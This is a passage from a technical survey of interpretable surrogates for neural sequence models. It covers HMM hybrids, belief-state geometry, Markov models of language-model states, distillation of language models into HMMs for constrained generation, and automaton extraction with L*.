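| Shakespeare | 10 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.16 | −2.12 |
| Shakespeare | 15 | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −2.03 |
| Shakespeare | 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
| Linux | 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.25 | −2.37 |
| Linux | 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.07 | −2.19 |
| Linux | 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Linux | 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.85 | −1.91 |

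Most hybrids slightly outperform an LSTM with the same number of dimensions, but the advantage shrinks as the LSTM grows. With 20 HMM states, the sequential hybrid's lead on Linux falls from 0.29 to 0.03. On Shakespeare, the sequential hybrid with 10 HMM states is slightly worse than the LSTM alone at 15 and 20 dimensions. Joint training gives the best results on Shakespeare but does worse than sequential training on the two larger texts, so Krakovna and Doshi-Velez suggest that it helps more when data are scarce.

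A hybrid also has more parameters than a plain LSTM with the same number of LSTM dimensions, because each HMM state adds a column of weights to the output layer. The sequential hybrid's advantage disappears when parameter counts are about equal. On Shakespeare, the sequential hybrid with 5 LSTM dimensions and 20 HMM states has 2,165 parameters and scores −2.26, while a plain LSTM with 10 dimensions has 2,130 and scores −2.23. On Linux, a hybrid with 4,830 parameters scores −2.07 and a plain LSTM with 4,845 scores −2.03. The joint hybrid on Shakespeare is an exception, scoring −2.21 with only 1,515 parameters.

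The case for the hybrid therefore depends on whether it is easier to understand, and the evidence for that is a set of visualizations. For a hybrid with 10 HMM states and 10 LSTM dimensions, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez colored each character of the training text by its most relevant HMM state. They then colored the same text by 10 k-means clusters of the LSTM's vectors.

The HMM and the LSTM seem to learn partly different features. On Shakespeare, one HMM state marks spaces, another marks punctuation and the ends of words, and a third marks some vowels. The LSTM clusters also mark spaces, but they mark punctuation less completely and don't mark vowels. On the Linux code, an HMM state separates comments and indentation from other spaces, while the LSTM clusters distinguish opening brackets from closing ones.

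The pictures don't show that either component relies on these categories to make predictions. Both components have just read the character being colored, so a cluster of spaces may only reflect the input. K-means would return 10 clusters even if the vectors had no natural groups. A better test would be to remove one HMM state from the output layer and see which predictions change.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also trained decision trees to predict single LSTM dimensions from the preceding characters. On the Linux code, most of the 10 dimensions tracked comment symbols. This overlap makes it somewhat less likely that the dimensions can be interpreted one by one.

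### Correcting an HMM with a tree-regularised GRU

Wu and colleagues give the network a narrower role. In their GRU-HMM, the HMM predicts a yes-no label from its state probabilities, and a GRU models the remaining errors. Tree regularisation applies only to the GRU's output. If the penalty is strong enough, the GRU contributes nothing and the HMM predicts the label alone.

They tested this on the signal-and-noise task. The hybrids below have 5 HMM states and 15 GRU units:

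| Model | AUC | APL |
|---|---|---|
| HMM alone, 5 states | 0.936 | 25.6 |
| GRU-HMM, no tree penalty | 0.949 | 36.7 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 50 | 0.953 | 12.6 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 500 | 0.958 | 5.2 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 900 | 0.957 | 3.9 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 5,000 | 0.954 | 1.9 |
| GRU-HMM, λ = 7,000 | 0.936 | 0.0 |

An AUC of 0.957 at an average path length (APL) of 3.9 looks far better than anything the GRU achieved without an HMM. The tree-regularised GRU had an AUC of 0.828 at a similar APL of 3.4.

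However, the two path lengths measure different things, because the GRU's tree mimics the whole model, while the GRU-HMM's tree mimics only the GRU's correction to the HMM. As the first and last rows of the table show, the hybrid at λ = 7,000 has the same AUC as the HMM alone to five decimal places, but its APL is 0 and the HMM's is 25.6. A tree that mimicked the entire hybrid would probably need paths about as long as the HMM's at every λ.

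A person can inspect the HMM's five states directly, so it may be unfair to judge the model by the size of a tree, but following a prediction by hand is still a lot of work. At each time step, the reader has to update five state probabilities, which takes 25 multiplications for the transitions and up to 70 for the 14 features. A 50-step sequence therefore takes up to 4,750 multiplications. The HMM is more readable than a GRU, but it doesn't meet Lipton's standard of simulability.

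The task also suits the design unusually well, because its labels depend on an HMM's state and on feature 0. The hybrid's HMM can estimate the state, so the GRU's correction mainly has to check feature 0, which needs only a very small tree.

The speech task is a harder test because no HMM generated the data. An HMM with 25 states reached an AUC of 0.913 on its own. Adding a GRU with 50 units and no tree penalty raised the AUC to 0.969, at an APL of 67. A penalty that cut the APL to 10 lowered the AUC to 0.929, losing most of the gain from the GRU. Both this hybrid and the HMM alone did better than the tree-regularised GRU, which had an AUC of 0.900 at an APL of 28. This suggests that the hybrid's good results at short path lengths come mostly from the HMM. Wu and colleagues also report results for the hybrid on sepsis and HIV data.

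### Whether a recurrent network has discrete states

Fitting an HMM to a network's hidden states makes most sense if those states fall into distinct groups. The fit can't show whether they do, because the algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks to imitate HMMs with known states, then examined what the networks had learned.

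The networks were plain recurrent networks with 50 to 200 ReLU units. Their only input was random Gaussian noise, and at each step they produced one of three symbols. The HMMs were chains of two to five states, a three-state model in which any state could follow any other, and a ring of four states. In the two-state chain, the first state produced symbol 1 and the second produced symbol 3, each with probability 0.99, and the chance of switching states was 5% per step.

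The training loss, called the Sinkhorn divergence, compares whole batches of sequences, because both the network and the HMM are random and comparing them symbol by symbol would be pointless. It softly matches each network sequence with similar HMM sequences and measures the remaining distance between them. Torre and colleagues trained 150 networks on 30,000 sequences each, kept those that converged, and studied mainly networks with 150 units and 100 noise inputs. These networks closely matched the HMMs' symbol frequencies and the transitions from one symbol to the next.

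Torre and colleagues found that, without noise, recurrent networks that imitated HMMs settled at a single point wherever they started. With noise, the hidden state of the network imitating a two-state HMM travelled around a closed loop in one direction, rather than occasionally jumping between two resting points as one might expect. The loop's radius grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

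The speed along the loop varies a great deal. To measure it, Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each location and counted the steps until the most likely symbol changed:

| Zone | Average steps until the symbol changes | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | The network lingers, and noise decides where it goes next |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | Small pushes can send it onward |
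| Transition | Fewer than 2 | It moves to the next cluster almost regardless of noise |

In the two-state network, they traced the switching to six "kick neurons", three for each direction. While the network is in one cluster, the three that can switch it to the other are off because their total input is well below zero. Two larger groups of units accumulate the random input and gradually change this total. When it rises above zero, the three kick neurons turn on, excite one another, inhibit the opposite three, and send the network to the other cluster.

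Interventions support this account. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, or removed the noise that reached them through the larger groups, the network stayed in its current cluster. When they doubled either one, the network overshot the next cluster. The same changes to units outside these groups left the switching intact. These interventions are much stronger evidence than colored text because they show which units cause the behavior.

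The result for longer chains matters most for extraction because it shows that two systems can produce nearly the same sequences without going through the same states. Networks that imitated chains of three, four or five states didn't develop extra slow regions. They produced the intermediate symbol probabilities by changing how the output layer reads the position on the loop. An HMM fitted to the hidden states of the five-state network might therefore find two main states instead of five, even though a five-state HMM describes its output well.

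The HMM may also imitate the network less closely than its scores indicate. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, but a two-state HMM's chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has been there. None of their four measures directly compares how long the network and the HMM go between switches.

They acknowledge that their HMMs were small and symmetrical. Their networks also generate sequences from noise, whereas an LSTM reading text has to keep track of new information from every character.

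### Discrete states and continuous beliefs

There is a theoretical reason to expect a network that reads and predicts to track probabilities over hidden states rather than a few discrete states. In the two-state text example, the HMM assigns probability 0.69 to being inside a word and 0.31 to being at the end of one. If the next character is a space, multiplying each probability by that state's chance of producing a space gives 0.0345 and 0.186, and dividing by their sum gives 0.16 and 0.84. This pair of probabilities is called a belief state. An ideal predictor has to keep track of it, and different texts lead to many different belief states even though the HMM has only two states.

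In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such beliefs in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained one on sequences from a three-state HMM. Every belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this HMM the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief for each input from the network's 64 activations.

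The regression reproduced the fractal, even when Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern.

A second process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network thus kept information that matters only for later predictions. In this case, the beliefs were spread over several layers, and the regression worked well only when it used all the layers together.

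*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) cites the same linear pattern in recurrent networks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to pretrained language models prompted with HMM sequences.

These results help explain why the HMM fitted to LSTM states did so poorly. If a network stores beliefs, clustering its hidden states divides a continuous space into regions, so each state of the fitted HMM stands for a group of similar beliefs and the differences within the group are lost. Regression avoids this loss, but it requires knowing the HMM that generated the data, and no such HMM is known for ordinary text.

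### Markov models of language-model states

Researchers have nevertheless fitted Markov models to the hidden states of language models, usually to detect or compare kinds of behavior rather than to reproduce predictions. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, start from the outputs of a model's layers, which for Llama-7B come to 131,072 numbers per token (a word or part of a word). They build the Markov model in four steps:

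1. Reduce the numbers to a few dimensions with principal component analysis.
2. Divide the reduced space into abstract states, either with a regular grid or by clustering.
3. Count how often each abstract state follows another, and turn the counts into transition probabilities.
4. Give each state the average score of the examples that pass through it, for instance how truthful the answers were.

The result is a Markov chain, whose states are directly known, unlike those of an HMM. LUNA can also fit an HMM that treats the abstract states as observations. A new answer that passes through low-scoring states or makes rare transitions may contain an error.

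Song and colleagues tested 180 settings on three language models and seven datasets. For adversarial inputs (inputs altered to cause mistakes), the detector's AUC reached 0.83, but the results depended heavily on the settings. The chain may be useful as an alarm, but it is less useful as an explanation because a grid with 10 intervals in each of three dimensions has 1,000 states. *ReGA* (2025) uses a similar chain to score the safety of language-model inputs and outputs. The chain's transitions ignore which token comes next, because a separate transition table for every token in a large vocabulary isn't feasible. Such a chain describes typical paths but can't compute how a particular word changes the model's state.

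Other work records the hidden state at the end of each sentence and gives each discrete state its own rule for predicting the next hidden state. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight language models. A single linear rule had an R² of about 0.51. A model that switches between four linear rules, with Markov transitions between them, reached about 0.68 on held-out data. They suggest that the four rules could correspond to phases of reasoning, such as breaking down a problem or getting stuck in a loop. But the model works in 40 dimensions that keep only about half of the variance, and four linear rules can approximate a smooth curve better than one even if there are no phases.

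Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, use a similar switching model to compare ordinary language models with versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. They measure the effective number of states, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, and persistence, the share of sentences after which the state stays the same. The averages over four benchmarks are:

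| Model pair | Effective states (ordinary / reasoning) | Persistence (ordinary / reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.60 / 4.65 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 / 5.30 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 / 5.80 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.25 / 5.59 | 0.74 / 0.79 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence rose substantially only for Llama and fell slightly for one Qwen model. The most consistent change was that transitions became less uniform, which made the next state easier to predict from the current one.

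Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether a Markov chain is a suitable model. If it is, the one-step transition probabilities determine the two-step ones. For example, if a two-state chain stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.2, then a chain that starts in state 1 will be there two steps later with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The reasoning models' state sequences came much closer to this relation than shuffled sequences did. Shuffling the sentences also removed the switching model's advantage over a single linear rule, so the model captures something about the order of the reasoning.

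Their test of whether the states are real is less convincing. They kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned which rule applied at each step, and predictions got much worse. Predictions would also get much worse if the hidden state moved along a smooth curve and the algorithm had cut that curve into arbitrary pieces, because each rule would fit only its own piece.

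## Distilling language models into hidden Markov models

Researchers can also train an HMM to imitate a language model using text that the model generates, without access to its hidden states. They use this surrogate mainly to steer the language model, because an HMM can compute probabilities about future text that would take a lot of computation to get from the language model.

### Fitting the HMM

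Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced a system called GeLaTo, which distils GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019. They sampled sequences of up to 32 tokens from GPT-2 and fitted an HMM with 4,096 states by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probabilities that make the samples as likely as possible. This also brings the HMM closer to the language model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

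D = E[log p_LM(x)] − E[log p_HMM(x)]

E is the average over texts x that the language model generates. The first term doesn't depend on the HMM, so the only way to lower D is to raise the second. Suppose the language model generates only two texts, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the HMM gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Then D is about 0.09, and it would be zero only if the HMM gave both texts the same probabilities as the language model.

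In practice the fit only approximates the minimum, because the samples are finite and the usual fitting algorithm, expectation–maximisation (EM), can stop at a local optimum. EM alternates between estimating which state produced each token and updating the HMM's probabilities to fit those estimates. GeLaTo fitted its HMM in 40 rounds, each with 200,000 new samples. Generating the text can take longer than the fitting. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) used a single graphics processor and needed about 18 hours to sample ten million texts from GPT-2 large, then two hours to fit an HMM the same size as GeLaTo's.

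A larger HMM should fit better, but EM tends to waste the extra states when it starts from random values. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022), in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*, trained HMMs with 128 to 1,250 states on Wikipedia text, and with random starts the results stopped improving almost immediately. Latent variable distillation gives EM a better starting point:

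1. Take a position in the 32-token training sequences, such as position 30, and use the language network BERT to turn the tokens from there to the end into an embedding (a list of numbers that reflects meaning).
2. Group these embeddings with k-means into as many clusters as the HMM has states.
3. Treat each sequence's cluster number as its hidden state at that position, and repeat for the other positions.
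4. Now that every state is known, calculate the transition and emission probabilities by counting.
5. Run EM on the text alone to refine them.

The idea is that similar endings should come from the same state. With this initialization, the HMMs kept improving as they got larger. GeLaTo also uses this technique.

### Looking ahead

Suppose a user wants a sentence to contain the word "park". Call this condition α. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of the next token is

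p(next | text, α) ∝ p_LM(next | text) × p_LM(α | text, next)

The language model supplies the first factor directly. The second is the chance that the finished sentence will satisfy α, and computing it exactly means adding up every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens to go, there are about 10⁴⁷ of them. GeLaTo therefore takes the second factor from the HMM:

p(next | text, α) ∝ p_LM(next | text) × p_HMM(α | text, next)

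The HMM can compute this exactly because, once its current state is known, earlier tokens have no further effect on the future. Let Sₖ(z) be the chance that "park" appears within the next k words if the current state is z. Starting from S₀ = 0, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the sentence:

Sₖ(z) = Σ T(z, z′) [e(z′) + (1 − e(z′)) Sₖ₋₁(z′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states z′, T(z, z′) is the probability of moving from z to z′, and e(z′) is the probability that z′ produces "park".

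For example, an HMM might have two states, "outdoor" and "indoor". The outdoor state produces "park" with probability 0.25, and the indoor state never does. The HMM stays in the outdoor state with probability 0.8 and in the indoor state with probability 0.9. With one word left, the chance that "park" still appears is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from the outdoor state and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 from the indoor state. With two words left, the formula gives 0.325 and 0.0625.

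The sentence so far is "She", and two more words will follow the next one. The language model gives "cooks" a higher probability than "walks". The HMM's probability of being outdoors is 0.9 after "walks" and 0.1 after "cooks", so the chance of "park" after "walks" is 0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 × 0.0625, or about 0.299.

| Next word | Language model | HMM's chance of "park" | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
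| walks | 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.090 | 0.59 |
| cooks | 0.70 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.41 |

If "park" still hasn't appeared when only one word is left, the HMM's factor is zero for every other word, so the system has to choose "park". The condition is therefore guaranteed even if the HMM matches the language model very poorly. A good match makes the sentence lead up to "park" instead of having it forced in at the end.

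The formula also assumes that satisfying α does not affect a sentence's fluency, given the text so far. This assumption fails if the language model was trained to use keywords from its prompt. In that case, GeLaTo raises the HMM's next-token probabilities to the power 0.3 and the language model's to the power 0.7, then multiplies them.

### Keywords and finite automata

Zhang and colleagues tested GeLaTo on CommonGen, where the task is to write a natural sentence that uses three to five given words in any inflection. GeLaTo always used all the words. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences from 0 to 100, was 29.0, slightly higher than the 28.6 of A\*esque, a method that searches for good sentences. GeLaTo was also faster, taking 70 to 143 seconds per sentence even with its widest search, while A\*esque took 473 to 613. When the language models had been trained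 on the task with the keywords in the prompt, GeLaTo's lead in BLEU was much larger (34.1 against 28.2), but it was slower than A\*esque.

GeLaTo handles only keywords, and its worst-case running time doubles with each additional keyword. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ctrl-G, which accepts any condition that a finite automaton can check. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete. In Ctrl-G, the user or a program writes the automaton to express the condition, whereas other researchers extract automata from networks as surrogates.

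The backward calculation now covers every pair of an HMM state and an automaton state. Its running time grows in proportion to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton, and h is the number of HMM states. It runs well on graphics processors, so Ctrl-G could use 32,768 HMM states. Using the same GPT-2 model as GeLaTo, Ctrl-G had a BLEU score of 31.5 on CommonGen.

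Zhang and colleagues also distilled TULU2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, into a hidden Markov model using five million samples. They asked crowd workers to rate story passages and counted a passage as satisfactory if it met the conditions and scored above 3 out of 5. When the task was to fill a gap in a story using given phrases and a given length, 82% of Ctrl-G's passages were satisfactory, compared with 14% of GPT-4's. When the task was only to continue a story under the same conditions, 90% of Ctrl-G's passages and 57% of GPT-4's were satisfactory. GPT-4 received the conditions in its prompt, and newer models may follow such prompts better.

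The gap-filling results are also some evidence that the HMM captures more than word counts. TULU2 received only the text before the gap, and Ctrl-G treated the text after it as part of the condition, so all information about the later text came through the HMM. With no other conditions, readers rated these passages 3.77, about the same as GPT-4's (3.79) and well above those from a TULU2 model trained to fill gaps (2.68).

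### Tone and context

No simple automaton can check whether a text is polite, so TRACE, Weng and colleagues' system, gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score a text. If an insult has a weight of 0.3 and every other word has a weight of 1, a text with two insults scores 0.09. The HMM can compute the exact expected score over all possible continuations using the same kind of backward calculation.

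The scoring is crude because it ignores word order. Its cross-entropy loss on toxicity (lower is better) was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. TRACE still reduced toxicity more than several methods that use neural classifiers, which suggests that exact lookahead can make up for a weak classifier. This result calls for caution, partly because the same automatic service, Perspective, supplied both the training scores and the final toxicity scores.

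Weng and colleagues also fitted weights for 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, taking about three seconds for each. They report better role-playing than prompting produced, but they measured it with the same classifiers that had steered the text, which makes the comparison close to circular.

A more basic weakness of the HMM itself is that its predictions can fail to reflect relevant context. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a distilled HMM the text "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". The predictions for the next word hardly changed, although "season" and "game" make sense mainly for a coach.

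They also prove a limit on any HMM's memory. An HMM carries information about the past only through its current state, so with h states, the past can provide at most log₂(h) bits of information about the future. This limit is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768, while identifying a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 15.6 bits.

Their remedy is to let the language model read the past and the HMM predict the future:

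q(future | text) = Σ q(z | text) q(future | z)

The sum runs over the HMM's states z. A small trained layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into the state probabilities q(z | text). The HMM's tables stay fixed, so the system can still do the backward calculations in advance. The 12-bit limit still applies, but the language model can make better use of those bits.

This reduced perplexity by about 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average.) In other words, the plain HMM's next-token perplexity was about 2.5 times as high. The benefits for steering were smaller:

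| Method | Average highest toxicity | Chance of a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| DPO (fine-tuning on preferences) | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 |
| TRACE with plain HMM | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| TRACE with neural HMM | 0.152 | 1.5% | 29.8 |

The toxicity figures cover 25 continuations of each prompt. A separate model computes perplexity as a measure of fluency, and DPO's low perplexity is accompanied by less varied text. Nearly all the reduction in toxicity comes from the plain HMM. Generation takes about 10% longer with the plain HMM and 14% longer with the neural version. On CommonGen's validation data, the neural version raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.1 with a single linear layer and to 32.0 with a larger add-on.

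### Nested structures

Computer code and data formats contain nested brackets, which a finite automaton can track only up to a fixed depth. With two kinds of bracket, it needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, and at depth ten there are 1,024 of these. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) uses a pushdown automaton, which keeps the open brackets in a stack. Its method, PASTA-G, computes the probability of closing the top bracket within a given number of tokens, then combines these probabilities for the whole stack. The running time grows polynomially with the length of the text instead of exponentially.

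PASTA-G's probabilities agreed exactly with a brute-force count for texts of up to ten tokens, but Scribner and colleagues tested it on random HMMs with two states and one kind of bracket, not on a distilled language model. The method stores a number for every pair of HMM states, so going from 2 states to 4,096 would multiply the memory by about four million. Another obstacle is that a language model's tokens often don't line up with the symbols of a programming language. The speed comparison also overstates Ctrl-G's disadvantage. With one kind of bracket, an automaton only has to count the open ones, so the exponential growth they measured for Ctrl-G comes from how they built its automaton.

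### How close and how readable the HMM is

These papers measure how well the HMM matches the language model by likelihood or perplexity rather than by fidelity. As GeLaTo's HMM trained, it assigned higher probability to GPT-2's samples, and BLEU scores rose too. In TRACE, the amount of training data mattered less than Weng and colleagues suggest. With Gemma-2B as the language model, ten times as many samples lowered the average maximum toxicity only from 0.195 to 0.189.

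HMMs remain weak models of general text. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) reports a perplexity of 321 for an ordinary HMM trained directly on a large news corpus, and 190 for one with compressed probability tables that allow more states. A surrogate for a narrow task doesn't need to model general text well. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes an HMM distilled from about a billion tokens of a model's answers to 2,000 maths prompts. Deliberately overfitting the HMM to the problems used in later training gave better control.

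Ctrl-G's paper calls the HMM a "white-box approximation" of the language model. Each parameter has a plain meaning, such as the probability of moving from state 12 to state 907. But the HMM is far too large to meet Lipton's standard of simulability. Its 32,768 states have more than a billion transition probabilities, out of about two billion parameters in total, and updating the state probabilities after one token takes about a billion multiplications.

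Such an HMM is tractable, meaning that a computer can answer certain questions about it exactly and in reasonable time. Tractability is separate from whether a person can understand the model. The hospital's three-node tree is both tractable and understandable. A page of logical conditions on 100 yes-no features may be easy to read, yet counting the inputs that satisfy all of them can be infeasible. A distilled HMM can also help someone study a language model, for example by estimating how likely a given word is to appear later in a text. However, the calculated probability is exact only for the HMM, and the coach example shows how far the two models can differ.

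Shrinking the HMM until a person could read it would make the match much worse. With 20 states, the number Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used for their LSTM, it could carry at most 4.3 bits of information from the past to the future.

A large HMM might still be partly readable if its individual states had recognisable meanings. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence of this for images, using a related probabilistic model trained with the same technique. They displayed patches from four randomly chosen clusters, and the patches within each cluster looked alike. But these clusters come from another network's embeddings and are only the starting point for training, which can change what each state represents. The patches therefore don't show what the finished model's states mean.

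## Extracting finite automata from sequence models

A finite automaton, the kind of machine that checks conditions in Ctrl-G, can also serve as a surrogate for a trained network that accepts or rejects sequences. The automaton is in exactly one state at a time, and a fixed table gives the next state for each symbol it reads. It's therefore easier to follow than an HMM, whose reader has to update a probability for every state. For example, this automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s:

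| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | If the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Accept |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Reject |

The string 1101 takes the automaton through Odd, Even, Even and Odd, so the automaton rejects it. A recurrent network trained on this task has no such table. Its hidden state can differ slightly after every string, so the main problem in extraction is deciding which hidden states count as the same automaton state.

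### Cutting up the state space

Omlin and Giles proposed an early solution in 1996, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe and test again. It divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells. Each cell becomes a state of the automaton:

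1. Start with the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state.
2. From that hidden state, feed the network each possible symbol and record the cell it moves to.
3. Repeat this for every new cell, letting the first hidden state that reached the cell stand for all the others in it.
4. When no new cells appear, minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

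Suppose a network for the even-1s task has one hidden unit, which takes only four values:

| Hidden value | Next value on 0 | Next value on 1 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 0.4 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Reject |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Reject |

With two intervals, the boundary falls at 0.5 and the method finds the correct automaton. With four intervals, it finds four states, and minimisation merges them into the same two. But with three intervals, the middle one contains both 0.4 and 0.6. The method reaches 0.4 first, so it treats the whole interval as accepting, and the automaton wrongly accepts the string 10. Using more intervals can therefore make the result worse, and the method has no step that would detect the mistake.

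A very fine cut avoids such mistakes but produces too many cells. With q = 2, the networks Omlin and Giles used, which had 8 hidden units, have 256 cells, while a network with 50 units has about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues applied the method to their own networks with q = 2, it hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and gave no answer for nearly all strings of 1,000 symbols. The answers they did give were often over 99% accurate, but possibly only because almost every hidden state had its own cell.

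*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses no grid and merges two hidden states only if they overlap. If enough of them do, the result is a finite automaton. This works only if training has made the hidden states coincide, as can happen on a parity task like this one.

### Learning from queries

Weiss and colleagues start from strings instead of cells. They use L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which needs answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the two disagree.

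L\* stores the answers in an observation table. Each row is a string, each column is an ending to add to it, and the entry records whether the network accepts the combined string. Two strings with identical rows count as the same state. For the even-1s network, L\* proceeds as follows:

1. The first row is the empty string, and the only column is the empty ending. The network accepts, so the first state is an accepting one.
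2. The network accepts 0, which matches the existing row. It rejects 1, which matches no row, so 1 becomes a second state.
3. From the second state, the network rejects 10 and accepts 11. Both match existing rows.
4. The table is now "closed", meaning that every one-symbol extension matches a known state. L\* reads off the two-state automaton above and submits it to an equivalence query.

This took five membership queries. Now suppose that training went wrong and the network rejects only those strings that contain exactly one 1. It gives the same five answers, so L\* proposes the same automaton. The equivalence query then returns the counterexample 111, which the automaton rejects and the network accepts. L\* adds the ending 1 as a second column:

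| String | Empty ending | Ending 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Accept |
| 11 | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Reject |
| 10 | Reject | Accept |
| 110 | Accept | Accept |
| 111 | Accept | Accept |

The string 11 matches the empty string in the first column but differs in the second, so it becomes a third state. The new automaton's states stand for no 1s, one 1, and two or more 1s. This automaton matches the faulty network exactly, and a reader can see the fault in it immediately.

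Sometimes L\* needs extra columns even when the network is right. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) gives the example of strings with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s. The strings *a* and *b* look alike at first because both are rejected, but appending *a* to each separates them, since *aa* is accepted and *ba* is not.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, while L\*, which can choose the strings it queries, runs in time polynomial in the number of states.

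### Finding counterexamples

The equivalence query is the difficult part, because nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second automaton, built from cells of hidden states as in the older method. This automaton starts with a single cell that covers all hidden states, and they explore it in parallel with the automaton from L\*.

In the example, the empty string leads to this cell and to the state Even. The string 1 leads to the same cell but to the state Odd, so at least one of the two automata is wrong. To find out which, the algorithm finds an ending that separates Even from Odd (here, the empty ending), adds it to both strings, and runs them through the network. If the network's outputs differ from those of the L\* automaton, the algorithm has found a counterexample. If they match, the cell is too coarse and has to be split.

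Here the network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the cell caused the conflict. A support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, separates the hidden values 0.1 and 0.9 at about 0.5. The next pass finds no conflicts, so extraction ends.

Each such split adds only one cell, however many hidden units the network has. The exception is the first split, which cuts along as many as ten hidden dimensions at once, because otherwise the process tends to stop at an automaton that is too small.

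Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final automaton is there because the network distinguishes particular strings. However, the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, so the method can't prove that the surrogate is exact.

### Results on recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues first used the seven Tomita grammars, standard test languages over 0 and 1 that need at most five states. The method recovered the correct automaton from all seven GRUs, in under two seconds each. They then generated random automata, trained LSTMs and GRUs with 50 to 500 hidden units per layer to imitate them, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. Each row below covers 18 networks:

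| Symbols | True number of states | Extractions with the true number | Largest extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 of 18 | 6 states |
| 5 | 5 | 10 of 18 | 150 states |
| 3 | 10 | 11 of 18 | 155 states |

Adding two symbols hurt about as much as doubling the number of states. Larger networks were not harder to extract from. With 500 hidden units, 17 of 18 extractions had the true number of states, compared with 8 of 18 for networks with 50. On strings of 1,000 symbols, average fidelity was above 99.8% in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and language size, and about 93% in the other two. In one of those two, an extraction had stopped at a two-state automaton.

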